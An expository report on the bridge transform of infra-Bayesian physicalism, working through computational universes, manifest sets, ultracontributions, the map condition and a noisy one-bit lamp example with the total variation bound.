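# The bridge transform in infra-Bayesian physicalism

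## The question and the mathematics it needs

The bridge transform is a mathematical operation for deciding which programs a physical world runs. It takes a joint belief about what the physical world is like and what various programs output, and produces a belief about which facts concerning those outputs the physical world contains. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alexander Appel published it in November 2021 as the central construction of a theory they named infra-Bayesian physicalism. Informally, the test compares how the physical world would look if a program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. If the results differ completely, the world runs the program, and if they are identical, there is no ground for saying that it does. Most of the technical work goes into defining these counterfactuals, and the difference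 between them, exactly for someone who is uncertain about both physics and programs.

Kosoy and Appel wanted an answer because of a problem in the theory of learning agents. AIXI, the standard model of an ideal learner, puts a fixed boundary between agent and environment and states every hypothesis in terms of what the agent will observe. The laws of physics therefore become a hypothesis only when combined with "bridge rules", which translate particles or quantum fields into, say, the pixel values of the agent's camera. Kosoy called this translation "something monstrous" when she spoke to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Stating hypotheses in terms of observations also distorts what the agent finds plausible. Suppose a towel covers the camera. To the agent, "the constants of physics change whenever all pixels are black" is hardly more complex than "physics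 goes on as before", because an all-black image is a simple input, however intricate it is as an arrangement of particles. Kosoy and Appel proposed to state hypotheses from a bird's-eye view instead. The agent, which can have access to its own source code, searches the world that a hypothesis describes for places where that code runs, and it should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. This removes the need to write bridge rules by hand, but the search requires a general account of when a physical world runs a program, which the bridge transform is meant to supply.

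Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism, which is closer to its metaphysical claim that whether something exists depends on whether the universe contains a particular computation. The older name was still in use in April 2025, when Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a revision of the transform.

### Computational universes and physical states

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite alphabet of possible outputs. A computational universe y is a function from R to Σ, which assigns an output to every program. The set of all such functions is Γ = Σ^R. If R contains ten programs that each output one bit, Γ has 2^10 = 1,024 elements. We can replace a program that has a longer output with several programs that each compute one bit of it.

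Ogren gives examples of questions an element of Γ might answer: what 7×9 is, whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, or what colour a certain cell is after a million steps of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) from a given starting position. Only one computational universe has all the answers right, and the agent does not know which. Many of the others are incoherent, because Γ contains every function from programs to outputs. If one program tests whether a number is prime and another tests whether it is composite, some element of Γ has both answering yes. An agent that knows both answers can't be yes can rule out such universes through its beliefs, but Γ still contains them.

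A program that never halts has no output, so strictly speaking no element of Γ can be true of it. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel worried about this at first, then saw that it did not matter. Every computational universe still assigns the program some output, but no physical evidence ever bears on that output, so the agent remains uncertain about it. Filan had suggested the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, as a claim that might hold in some computational universes and not in others. Kosoy accepted the example but noted that no single program can settle the conjecture, only check it up to some finite limit.

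The other ingredient is Φ, the set of physical states. A physical state x is a complete description of the physical world in the vocabulary of one hypothesis, normally covering an entire history rather than a single moment. Φ might consist of all histories of a two-state cellular automaton on a small grid with joined edges. A three-by-three grid over two time steps has 18 cells, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 physical states, most of which violate the automaton's rule. Φ might also consist of the possible records of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, or of descriptions of the actual universe according to some physical theory. The only requirement is that Φ be finite, and even this is a simplification Kosoy and Appel adopted for convenience.

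Every hypothesis an agent considers uses the same Γ, but each may have its own Φ. One can describe the world in terms of tables and chairs, and another in terms of atoms. Φ therefore cannot provide a common language for comparing hypotheses or stating what an agent cares about. Facts about programs can, so the theory needs a way to express them without mentioning Φ.

### How a set of universes encodes facts

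We can represent a fact about programs by the set of computational universes consistent with it, which is a subset of Γ. The manifest set, written α, is the subset that represents all the information the physical world contains about the programs. Two computational universes both belong to α when nothing in the physical world depends on which of them is true. The set α is an element of 2^Γ, the collection of all subsets of Γ.

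For two one-bit programs, P and Q, 10 denotes the computational universe in which P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0. Then Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}, and we read manifest sets as follows.

| α | Facts about P and Q that the world contains |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | none |
| {10, 11} | P outputs 1 |
| {01, 10} | the outputs differ |
| {00, 01, 10} | the outputs are not both 1 |
| {10} | P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0 |

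The smaller the set α, the more facts the world contains. A program is realized, or instantiated, under α when every computational universe in α gives it the same output. For example, the program P is realized under {10, 11} but Q is not, while both are realized under {10}.

The set {01, 10} shows why we need subsets rather than lists of running programs. Suppose a world's only trace of P and Q is a lamp that lights when their outputs differ, and the lamp is lit. Each program's output could still be 0 or 1, so neither program is realized, but the world does fix the parity of the pair. A list of running programs would omit this fact and be empty, just as it would be for a world with no lamp. Of the fifteen non-empty subsets of this Γ, nine correspond to lists: one for the empty list, four that fix a single output and four that fix both. The other six are the two parity sets and the four sets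 that exclude a single universe. Kosoy and Appel speak of "entanglement" between programs in such cases, in a sense unrelated to quantum mechanics. A single program can also be partly realized, if it has more than two possible outputs and α excludes some of them but leaves more than one.

Ogren illustrates the definition with 7×9. If every computational universe in α has 63 as the product, the world contains that computation. If one of them has 16 and another has 42, then nothing physical can depend on the product. In that case, nobody has done the multiplication on a working calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. The definition requires only that something physical varies with the answer, so a program can count as running without a processor or a sequence of steps.

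A manifest set does not by itself say which computational universe is true. If α is {10, 11}, the output of Q is still open as far as the physical world goes, though Q has an output all the same. The theory therefore keeps track of the pair (y, α): the true outputs, together with the set of outputs the world allows. Not every pair makes sense. With Γ = {1, 2, 3}, the pair (3, {1, 2}) would mean that only universes 1 and 2 are compatible with the physical world and that universe 3 is nevertheless the true one. The set of pairs free of this contradiction is

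elΓ = {(y, α) : y ∈ α}.

For P and Q there are 4 × 16 = 64 pairs, and 32 of them lie in elΓ because each computational universe belongs to exactly half of the subsets.

### Beliefs as sets of measures

Infra-Bayesianism, the older theory that infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on, represents a belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy and Filan discussed the example of an agent that sees one bit a day and has good theories about the even-numbered days but no idea about the odd ones. If a Bayesian agent treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses when only a third of them are ones, this false assumption can keep it from settling on the right theory for the even days, even though that theory was available to it. A set that contains every distribution over the odd bits assumes nothing about them, so it avoids this problem. Uncertainty represented by a set, with no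 weighting among its members, is called Knightian uncertainty. In the bridge transform, it applies mainly to the outputs of programs. If the agent assigned them a single probability distribution instead, the transform would return nearly every program as running.

The sets consist of contributions, which are slightly more general than probability distributions. A contribution on a finite set X is a function θ that gives each element of X a non-negative mass, with total mass at most 1. For example, the contribution (0.3, 0.7) on the two-point set {0, 1} gives mass 0.3 to 0 and 0.7 to 1. Another contribution, (0.3, 0.5), has total mass 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the mass left unassigned after ruling out some possibilities without rescaling the rest, not the mass of a third outcome. A contribution θ₁ is smaller than θ₂, written θ₁ ≤ θ₂, when θ₁ gives no point more mass than θ₂ does, so (0.3, 0.5)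 ≤ (0.3, 0.7).

An ultracontribution is a set Θ of contributions on X that is non-empty, closed (it includes its own boundary), convex (it includes every mixture of its members) and that contains, along with any member, all smaller contributions. The sources also write "homogenous ultracontribution" or "supracontribution". Suppose an agent believes that 0 has a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 and has nothing to say about where in between. The corresponding ultracontribution has (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4) as its extreme distributions, and it consists of all pairs (a, b) of non-negative numbers with

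a ≤ 0.6, b ≤ 0.7, a + b ≤ 1.

The set, which we call Θ₀, is a five-sided region in the plane with one corner at the origin. A set of this kind corresponds to an ordinary probability distribution when one member has full mass and all the others lie below it.

An agent evaluates a loss by its expectation under the worst member of the set. For a single contribution the expectation of a function f is θ(f) = ∑ θ(x)f(x), and for an ultracontribution it is

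Θ(f) = max θ(f), over all θ in Θ.

Let the loss f be 2 if the outcome is 0 and 10 if it is 1. The expected loss is 0.6 + 7 = 7.6 under (0.3, 0.7) and 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 under (0.6, 0.4). No other member of Θ₀ exceeds 7.6, so Θ₀(f) = 7.6. If the two losses are swapped, the same distributions give 4.4 and 6.8, and the expectation is 6.8. The worst distribution depends on the loss, so no single distribution gives the same expectations as the set. The two losses add up to 12 whatever the outcome, so their expectations under any single distribution would also add up to 12, but under Θ₀ they add up to 14.4.

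Admitting smaller contributions does not change the maximum expected loss, because shrinking a contribution cannot raise its expected loss when losses are nonnegative. Earlier infra-Bayesian work used utilities and took the minimum. Switching to losses and maxima changes the notation but not any decision.

If f is 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere, Θ(f) is the event's upper probability, the largest probability that any member of Θ assigns it. Under Θ₀, outcome 0 has upper probability 0.6 and outcome 1 has upper probability 0.7, so upper probabilities need not add up to 1. The lower limit of 0.3 on the probability of outcome 0 can still be recovered as 1 minus the upper probability of outcome 1.

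Total uncertainty over a set A, written ⊤_A, or ⊤ when A is clear, is the ultracontribution that contains every contribution with all its mass in A. On {0, 1} it is the whole triangle a + b ≤ 1. Both outcomes have upper probability 1, and the expectation of the loss (2, 10) is its worst value, 10. Under a fair coin the expectation would be 6. Someone who is totally uncertain about a bit would therefore pay more to avoid the bad outcome than someone who thinks it is fifty-fifty.

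This report repeatedly uses three operations on these objects. The pushforward along a function s from X to Y moves the mass at each point x to s(x), adding the masses of points that s sends to the same place. If s exchanges 0 and 1, the pushforward turns (0.3, 0.7) into (0.7, 0.3). If s sends both points to 1, it turns (0.3, 0.5) into (0, 0.8). The total mass stays the same. We push an ultracontribution forward by pushing forward each of its members. When s drops a coordinate, for example by taking (y, x) to x, the pushforward is called a projection, and it corresponds to taking a marginal distribution in ordinary probability.

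Restricting a contribution to a subset A, written χ with A as a subscript, removes the mass outside A and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, restricting (0.3, 0.7) to {1} gives (0, 0.7). Bayesian conditioning would then rescale this to (0, 1), but restriction deliberately omits that step to preserve how probable the remaining outcome was. Restricting every member of Θ₀ to {1} gives all contributions (0, b) with b at most 0.7. Keeping only the members of Θ₀ that have no mass on 0 gives the same set, because removing mass from any member of Θ₀ produces another member. Kosoy used this second description when she explained to Filan how to form counterfactuals. Supposing that a program outputs 1 means keeping only the contributions that give its other output probability zero.

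The semidirect product, written ⋉, builds a joint belief out of a belief about one thing and a rule for how another depends on it. Let Γ = {0, 1} for a single one-bit program, and let Φ = {dark, lit} for a lamp. Let ϕ assign to each computational universe a probability distribution over the lamp's states: if the program outputs 0 the lamp is dark with probability 0.9 and lit with 0.1, and if it outputs 1 the lamp is dark with probability 0.2 and lit with 0.8. For a contribution θ on Γ the product is

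(θ⋉ϕ)(y, x) = θ(y) · ϕ(y; x),

where ϕ(y; x) is the probability of x according to ϕ(y). With θ = (0.3, 0.7) this puts 0.27 on (0, dark), 0.03 on (0, lit), 0.14 on (1, dark) and 0.56 on (1, lit). The ultracontribution ⊤⋉ϕ lets θ range over all contributions on Γ. Its members are the joint measures

(0.9a, 0.1a, 0.2b, 0.8b), with a + b ≤ 1,

in the same order of pairs, and everything smaller. It describes someone who knows exactly how the lamp responds to the program and nothing at all about what the program outputs. The upper probability that the lamp is lit is 0.8, which the measure with a = 0 and b = 1 attains.

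### Physicalist hypotheses

A physicalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution Θ on Γ×Φ that has at least one member of total mass 1. The mass condition distinguishes a belief about the world from what is left after restricting a belief, such as the set of all (0, b) with b at most 0.7. The product ⊤⋉ϕ from the previous example is a physicalist hypothesis. Many instructive hypotheses are products of this form, but not all hypotheses are, since an agent may know something about the outputs or be partly ignorant of the physics.

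Suppose that in the earlier example of programs P and Q, with their four computational universes, the lamp is perfectly reliable, so it is lit when P outputs 1 and dark when P outputs 0, whatever Q does. Under total uncertainty about the outputs, the hypothesis Θ contains exactly those contributions whose mass lies on the four pairs (00, dark), (01, dark), (10, lit) and (11, lit). A second hypothesis Θ′, on the same Γ and Φ, has the lamp lit with probability one half in every computational universe. Both leave the outputs of P and Q completely uncertain, and they differ only in how the lamp is related to the outputs. Restricting Θ to the lit lamp leaves mass possible only on 10 and 11, the set that encodes "P outputs 1", so the lamp is evidence about P. Restricting Θ′ in the same way leaves all four universes possible, each with upper probability 0.5, so the lamp gives no evidence about either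 program.

One can infer what is running only from this correlation between outputs and physics. Kosoy told Filan that a hypothesis without it is "just not going to work". She does not expect anyone to specify it by hand. An agent would begin with a broad range of hypotheses, giving more weight to simpler ones. These hypotheses would correlate programs with physics in all sorts of ways, or not at all, and the agent would use its observations to favour some over others.

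With a reliable lamp, one can find the manifest set by checking which computational universes survive the restriction. This method fails for the lamp that misfires. When that lamp is lit, output 0 survives with upper probability 0.1 and output 1 with upper probability 0.8. Because both outputs survive, the method gives the full set {0, 1}, which would mean that the world contains no fact about the program, even though the lamp follows the output most of the time.

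## How the bridge transform is defined

The bridge transform considers every way of attaching manifest sets to a belief about outputs and physics, and keeps those that are consistent with the belief. It takes into account the difference between an upper probability of 0.1 and one of 0.8, which is lost when we only check which outputs survive a restriction. Because the transform doesn't calculate just one manifest set for each physical state, part of the mass can have a large manifest set while the rest has a small one, so the theory can express that a world runs a program only with some probability.

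### The two conditions

Let Θ be an ultracontribution on Γ×Φ. Its bridge transform Br(Θ) is a set of contributions on Γ×2^Γ×Φ, whose elements are triples (y, α, x) of a computational universe, a manifest set and a physical state. According to Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, a contribution θ on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The support condition: θ has mass only on triples in which y belongs to α. In symbols, supp θ ⊆ elΓ×Φ.
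2. The map condition: for every function s from Γ to Γ,

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ.

Here (s × id)∗ is the pushforward that applies s to y and leaves α and x alone, χ is the restriction to elΓ×Φ, and pr is the projection that drops α. We read the formula from right to left, as a procedure of three steps:

- Move the mass at each triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x).
- Delete the mass wherever s(y) does not belong to α.
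- Forget α, adding up the masses of triples that now have the same y and x.

The result is a contribution on Γ×Φ, which must belong to Θ. If it does not belong to Θ for even one map s, θ is not in the transform.

The procedure is easiest to follow when θ puts all its mass on one triple. We return to the example of programs P and Q, with a reliable lamp that is lit exactly when P outputs 1, and with total uncertainty about the outputs. Suppose θ puts mass 1 on (10, {10, 11}, lit). This triple means that P outputs 1, Q outputs 0, the lamp is lit, and the world contains only the fact that P outputs 1 about the programs. There are 256 maps from the four computational universes to themselves, but the result depends only on where a map sends 10.

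| s(10) | Is s(10) in {10, 11}? | What remains | Member of Θ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | mass 1 on (10, lit) | yes |
| 11 | yes | mass 1 on (11, lit) | yes |
| 00 | no | nothing | yes |
| 01 | no | nothing | yes |

"Nothing" is the contribution with no mass anywhere, which every ultracontribution contains. So θ belongs to Br(Θ).

If we enlarge the manifest set to {00, 10, 11}, a map that sends 10 to 00 no longer causes any deletion and leaves mass 1 on (00, lit). Θ has no such member, because the lamp is dark when P outputs 0, so the enlarged set fails. Of the eight subsets of Γ that contain 10, only {10, 11} and {10} pass. The set {10, 11} encodes exactly what a lit lamp reveals, that P outputs 1. The set {10} passes because the hypothesis does not rule out that the world also contains the output of Q. In general, shrinking α in any member of the transform gives another member.

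By the same reasoning, a point mass m on any (y, α, x) belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if Θ contains mass m on (y′, x) for every y′ in α. The manifest set α can therefore include a computational universe only if the belief Θ allows that universe to occur with the physical state x.

### Changing the outputs while keeping the facts

Kosoy and Appel interpret the definition to mean that one can change the computational universe freely as long as one preserves the facts that physics encodes. Kosoy similarly described the manifest set to Filan as the facts about the computational universe that the physics "encodes, or knows". If the world does not distinguish y from y′, then anyone who accepts y alongside the physical state x must also accept y′ alongside x.

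This differs slightly from the informal test, which fixes a program's output at 0, then at 1, and compares the resulting physics. Definition 1.1 fixes the physical state and varies the output. The constant maps connect the two approaches, because a constant map sends every computational universe to the same one and so fixes the program's output. If the program outputs 1 in that universe, the map sets the output to 1 and leaves the lamp as it was. The map condition then tests whether the belief allows that combination.

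The transform itself is also closed under changes to outputs. If θ belongs to Br(Θ), and we move its outputs by some map s and delete any mass that leaves α, the new contribution also belongs to Br(Θ). To see why, apply another map s′ to it. The remaining mass is at most what applying s and then s′ directly to θ would give, and Θ contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren gives an example of a belief with this property, where Γ = {1, 2, 3}. If the belief contains the point mass on (1, {1, 2, 3}), it must also contain the point masses on (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}), because a world that does not distinguish the three universes gives no reason to require universe 1.

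It matters that the procedure deletes the mass that leaves α rather than keeping it or moving it back. Without the deletion, α would play no part in the map condition, and θ would have to pass under every change of output, including changes that contradict what the world shows. For the reliable lamp, a change of output could move any mass on a lit state to (00, lit) and any mass on a dark state to (10, dark). Θ excludes both, so only the contribution with no mass would pass. With the deletion, a change of output imposes no requirement on θ where a fact in the world already rules that change out.

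The procedure also does not rescale the mass that remains after deletion. Suppose there is one program with a reliable lamp, and an agent thinks the program outputs 1 with probability at most 0.7. Let θ put 0.3 on (0, {0}, dark) and 0.7 on (1, {1}, lit). The constant map to 1 deletes the 0.3 and leaves 0.7 on (1, lit), which is a member of Θ. Rescaling would give the output 1 probability 1, which the agent's belief excludes, so θ would fail even though it contains nothing the agent disbelieves. This is one reason the theory uses contributions instead of probability distributions.

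### A version with expectations

To check the map condition directly, one has to decide whether a contribution is a member of Θ. The proofs use an equivalent condition that compares numbers. According to Lemma 1, the map condition holds if and only if, for every map s and every function g from Γ×Φ to the interval [0, 1],

∑ θ(y, α, x) · g(s(y), x) ≤ Θ(g),

where the sum runs over the triples with s(y) ∈ α. The left side is the expectation of g after we have moved the mass, deleted what left α and forgotten α. The right side is the expectation of g under Θ.

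The lemma relies on a general fact about ultracontributions, which Gergely Szűcs states as a duality in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The expectations that an ultracontribution Θ assigns to functions determine Θ completely. A contribution belongs to Θ exactly when, for every nonnegative function, its expectation is at most Θ's. This follows because a closed convex set is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. Nonnegative functions are enough to describe those half-spaces because Θ also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members.

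For the five-sided region Θ₀ from the previous section, three functions are enough. Their values on 0 and 1 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their expectations under Θ₀ are 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which give the three inequalities that describe the region. The contribution (0.65, 0.2) fails on the function (1, 0) because 0.65 is more than 0.6.

### The four maps for a one-bit program

With a single one-bit program, Γ is {0, 1} and only four combinations of output and manifest set satisfy the support condition. We write the mass that θ gives them at a physical state x as follows:

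- r₀(x) is the mass on (0, {0}, x), where the program outputs 0 and is realized.
- r₁(x) is the mass on (1, {1}, x), where it outputs 1 and is realized.
- n₀(x) is the mass on (0, {0, 1}, x), where it outputs 0 and is not realized.
- n₁(x) is the mass on (1, {0, 1}, x), where it outputs 1 and is not realized.

There are also four maps from {0, 1} to itself. Changing an output removes the mass in r₀ and r₁, since a one-element manifest set has room for only one output, whereas the mass in n₀ and n₁ survives every change. This is what each map leaves:

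| Map s | Mass left on (0, x) | Mass left on (1, x) |
|---|---|---|
| identity | r₀(x) + n₀(x) | r₁(x) + n₁(x) |
| constant 0 | r₀(x) + n₀(x) + n₁(x) | 0 |
| constant 1 | 0 | r₁(x) + n₀(x) + n₁(x) |
| swap | n₁(x) | n₀(x) |

Each row has to describe a member of Θ. By Lemma 1, this amounts to four inequalities, which must hold for every function g with values between 0 and 1:

- Identity: ∑ₓ [(r₀(x) + n₀(x)) g(0, x) + (r₁(x) + n₁(x)) g(1, x)] ≤ Θ(g)
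- Constant 0: ∑ₓ (r₀(x) + n₀(x) + n₁(x)) g(0, x) ≤ Θ(g)
- Constant 1: ∑ₓ (r₁(x) + n₀(x) + n₁(x)) g(1, x) ≤ Θ(g)
- Swap: ∑ₓ [n₁(x) g(0, x) + n₀(x) g(1, x)] ≤ Θ(g)

They become simpler when the hypothesis has the form ⊤⋉ϕ. A contribution is then a member of Θ if we can find weights a and b, with a + b ≤ 1, such that its mass on each (0, x) is at most a·ϕ(0; x) and its mass on each (1, x) is at most b·ϕ(1; x). For the constant maps we can give all the weight to one output, and the requirements are

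r₀(x) + n₀(x) + n₁(x) ≤ ϕ(0; x) and r₁(x) + n₀(x) + n₁(x) ≤ ϕ(1; x)

at every x. The unrealized mass at a physical state therefore cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities that ϕ gives to that state, and this limit leads to a formula for noisy traces in terms of the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ.

The misfiring lamp shows output 0 correctly with probability 0.9 and output 1 with probability 0.8. The simpler method gave the manifest set {0, 1}. To test it, suppose the program outputs 0 and attach {0, 1} to all the mass, so that n₀ is 0.9 at dark and 0.1 at lit. The constant map to 1 then puts a mass of 0.9 on (1, dark). But the lamp is dark with probability only 0.2 when the program outputs 1, so the transform rules out the claim that the world contains no fact about the program.

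The swap can exclude a contribution that the other three maps allow. One such contribution, for the same lamp, puts 0.2 on (0, {0, 1}, dark) and 0.1 on (1, {0, 1}, lit). The identity requires a weight of 0.2/0.9 on output 0 and 0.1/0.8 on output 1, about 0.35 in total, so the contribution passes. Both constant maps put 0.2 on dark and 0.1 on lit, which fits under either distribution. The swap puts 0.2 on (1, dark), which requires a weight of 1 on output 1, and 0.1 on (0, lit), which requires a weight of 1 on output 0. These weights add up to 2, more than the allowed total of 1, so the contribution fails.

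### Two basic properties

The transform should add information about manifest sets without changing what the agent already believed. Those beliefs are unchanged because forgetting α in every member of Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ (Proposition 2.1).

The proof has two halves. If θ is a member of Br(Θ), we can apply the map condition with s as the identity. No mass moves, and every y already belongs to its α by the support condition, so the procedure deletes nothing and only drops α. By the map condition, the result is in Θ.

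For the other half, we show that every member η of Θ arises in this way. We attach to each computational universe the manifest set that contains only that universe, so that the mass η(y, x) sits on (y, {y}, x). The support condition holds because y belongs to {y}. For any map s, the mass stays in place where s leaves y unchanged, and we delete it elsewhere because the new universe lies outside {y}. This leaves η with some of its mass removed, which is in Θ because Θ contains all contributions smaller than η. The new contribution is therefore in Br(Θ), and forgetting α turns it back into η.

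Br(Θ) is an ultracontribution. Moving, deleting and forgetting are linear operations that preserve the order between smaller and larger contributions, so Br(Θ), like Θ, is closed and convex and contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. If Θ is a physicalist hypothesis, Br(Θ) also has a member of total mass 1, since attaching {y} doesn't change the total mass.

A drawback of the construction in the second half is that Br(Θ) always allows for the possibility that the world runs all the programs in R, because a manifest set with one element fixes the output of every program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points this out for point masses, and this drawback was part of Ogren's reason for revising the transform.

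By Proposition 2.9, if Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂). A smaller set of contributions expresses a sharper belief, so sharpening a belief sharpens its transform. This holds because any map that turns θ into a member of Θ₁ also turns it into a member of Θ₂, and the support condition does not depend on the belief.

For example, let Θ₂ be total uncertainty about P, Q and the lamp together. Any contribution that meets the support condition then belongs to Br(Θ₂), and the upper probability that the world does not realize P is 1. Now let Θ₁ be the hypothesis that the lamp reliably shows the output of P. Under Θ₁, the manifest set cannot contain 00 or 01 when the lamp is lit, or 10 or 11 when it is dark, so the upper probability that the world does not realize P falls to 0. Sharpening a belief can never raise an upper probability of this kind.

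### How much there is to check

Checking the map condition directly means going through |Γ|^|Γ| maps, where |Γ| is the number of computational universes. There are 4 maps for a single one-bit program, 256 for two and 16,777,216 for three. For ten programs, the number of maps has 3,083 digits. Writing out a contribution also becomes impossible, because elΓ has |Γ| · 2^(|Γ|−1) pairs, a number with 311 digits for ten programs.

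Checking a point mass is much shorter, because we only have to look at the elements of α. If finitely many linear inequalities describe Θ, as they do for Θ₀, then finitely many also describe Br(Θ), so in small cases we can calculate any upper probability by linear programming. Kosoy and Appel give no general algorithm, but they mention that analysing priors with bounded computing resources might require understanding the transform's computational complexity.

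### Why this definition

Kosoy and Appel say that most of the justification for Definition 1.1 comes from the operation's "pleasing mathematical properties". They do not claim to have derived it from an analysis of what it means to run a program, and they say that the reading in terms of freely changing outputs was not their original motivation. Propositions 2.1 and 2.9 state two of the pleasing properties, but other definitions also have them. The proof of Proposition 2.1 requires only that the identity be one of the maps, and the proof of Proposition 2.9 works for any collection of maps. Both results would therefore still hold under a weaker condition on θ, with s ranging over fewer maps, including the identity. Ogren suggests that future research look for a list of properties that only one transform satisfies.

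Szűcs writes that using all maps s from Γ to itself "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". The definition treats Γ as a set with no further structure, so s may send any point to any other. In the intended application, though, a point of Γ assigns outputs to programs, and an arbitrary map need not treat each program's output separately. For instance, it can make the new output of program P depend on the old output of program Q.

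Szűcs does not propose a replacement, but an obvious candidate would be to allow only maps that change each program's output separately. For P and Q, each output can be mapped in four ways, which gives 16 maps instead of 256. The results are the same for every point mass, because the 16 maps still include one from any computational universe to any other, but they can differ when θ spreads its mass over several universes.

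For example, suppose the lamp depends only on P, and is dark with probability 0.8 if P outputs 0 and lit with probability 0.8 if P outputs 1. Let θ put 0.12 on (00, Γ, dark) and 0.12 on (01, Γ, lit). The manifest set is all of Γ, so no map causes any deletion. To cover mass 0.12 on a lamp state, a computational universe needs a weight of 0.15 if the state has probability 0.8 there, and 0.6 if it has probability 0.2. P outputs 0 in both 00 and 01, so a map that treats the programs separately gives P the same new output in both places. One lamp state is then likely and the other unlikely, so the weights total at most 0.75 and all 16 such maps pass. But a map that sends 00 to 10 and 01 to 00 makes both lamp states unlikely. The weights then total 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so θ fails Definition 1.1.

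The map responsible turns a difference in Q's output into a difference in P's output. Szűcs's reservation is about whether a test for running programs should include such a map. Szűcs's results on quantum mechanics depend mainly on being able to reach any computational universe from any other, which the 16 maps also allow, and Szűcs thinks the results might still hold in some form if the definition changed.

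## A one-bit program that leaves a noisy trace

Kosoy and Appel fully work out one family of cases. A single program outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent is wholly uncertain which. The physical state follows the distribution ϕ(0) if the output is 0 and ϕ(1) if it is 1. The hypothesis is therefore Θ = ⊤⋉ϕ with Γ = {0, 1}. How strongly the transform implies that the program runs depends only on how much ϕ(0) and ϕ(1) overlap.

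As an example we take a noisier lamp than the one that misfired earlier.

| | dark | lit |
|---|---|---|
| ϕ(0), if the program outputs 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ϕ(1), if the program outputs 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| the smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The overlap is the sum of the last row, 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

### Splitting the trace in two

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

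d(ϕ(0), ϕ(1)) = max |ϕ(0; A) − ϕ(1; A)|, over all subsets A of Φ.

For the lamp, the event "dark" has probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, and "lit" has 0.2 and 0.7. Both differ by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. In general, the distance equals 1 minus the overlap, because the difference is largest when A contains exactly the states that are more likely under ϕ(0) than under ϕ(1), and that difference is the mass of ϕ(0) that ϕ(1) does not match.

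The distance also measures how well one can guess the output from the trace. If a fair coin decided the output, the best rule would be to guess 0 when the lamp is dark and 1 when it is lit. This rule is right with probability (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which equals (1 + d)/2, compared with 0.5 for a guess made without the lamp.

Proposition 2.5 concerns ways of splitting the trace into a part that ignores the program and a part that may depend on it. Suppose that for both outputs

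ϕ(y) = (1 − p) · ϕ?(y-independent) + p · ϕ!(y),

where the first distribution, which Kosoy and Appel write ϕ?, is the same for both outputs, and the second, ϕ!, may differ. Then p is at least d(ϕ(0), ϕ(1)), and there is always a splitting in which p equals the distance. The lower limit holds because the shared part contributes equally to both sides and cancels when we subtract. The whole difference between ϕ(0) and ϕ(1) has to come from the other part, which has weight p and so cannot produce a difference larger than p.

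To find the best splitting for the lamp, we remove the overlap, (0.3, 0.2), from ϕ(0) and ϕ(1) and rescale it to the distribution (0.6, 0.4). This leaves 0.5 on dark from ϕ(0) and 0.5 on lit from ϕ(1). The lamp therefore behaves as if it depended on a hidden fair coin. On heads it is dark with probability 0.6 regardless of the program's output, and on tails it shows the output without error.

### The bound and a case that reaches it

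The coin suggests that the world runs the program at least half the time, and Proposition 2.6 gets the same number out of the bridge transform. Let U be the event that the manifest set is {0, 1}, so that the program is unrealized. According to the proposition, the upper probability of U under Br(⊤⋉ϕ) is exactly

1 − d(ϕ(0), ϕ(1)).

Half of the proof follows from the constant maps, which limit the unrealized mass at each physical state to the smaller of its two probabilities. The total unrealized mass is therefore at most the overlap. For the lamp, each member of the transform has at most 0.3 of unrealized mass on dark and at most 0.2 on lit.

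The other half needs a member of the transform that reaches the limit. Kosoy and Appel let the program output 0, attach the manifest set {0, 1} to the overlap, and attach {0} to the rest of ϕ(0). For the lamp this gives three triples:

| Output, manifest set, lamp | Mass |
|---|---|
| (0, {0}, dark) | 0.5 |
| (0, {0, 1}, dark) | 0.3 |
| (0, {0, 1}, lit) | 0.2 |

Any map that sends 0 to 0 gives mass 0.8 on (0, dark) and 0.2 on (0, lit), which is what the hypothesis predicts for output 0. Any map that sends 0 to 1 deletes the first triple, because 1 is not in {0}, and leaves 0.3 on (1, dark) and 0.2 on (1, lit). These are no larger than the 0.3 and 0.7 predicted for output 1. These two cases cover every map, because θ has no mass on output 1 and so it doesn't matter where a map sends 1. So θ is in the transform, with total mass 1 and unrealized mass 0.5.

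In a mirror-image case, the program outputs 1, with a mass of 0.5 on (1, {1}, lit) and the overlap again unrealized. So we could not determine from the true output alone which fraction of the mass is unrealized. The swap map restricts how the two outputs can share the unrealized mass, but it does not lower the maximum.

### What the probability is a probability of

In the lamp example, the program is realized with probability at least 0.5. This probability is the share of the mass on manifest sets that fix the program's output. Each triple has a definite manifest set, and for a one-bit program that set either fixes the output or leaves it completely open, so the result does not describe a program that runs only partway.

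In the member shown above, all the mass on the lit lamp is unrealized. The program outputs 0, so a lit lamp is misleading evidence for 1, and the transform allows the world to contain no fact about the program on these occasions. When the lamp is dark, 0.5 of the 0.8 is realized. Moving unrealized mass onto the manifest set {0} gives other members of the transform with smaller unrealized shares, so every probability of realization from 0.5 to 1 occurs.

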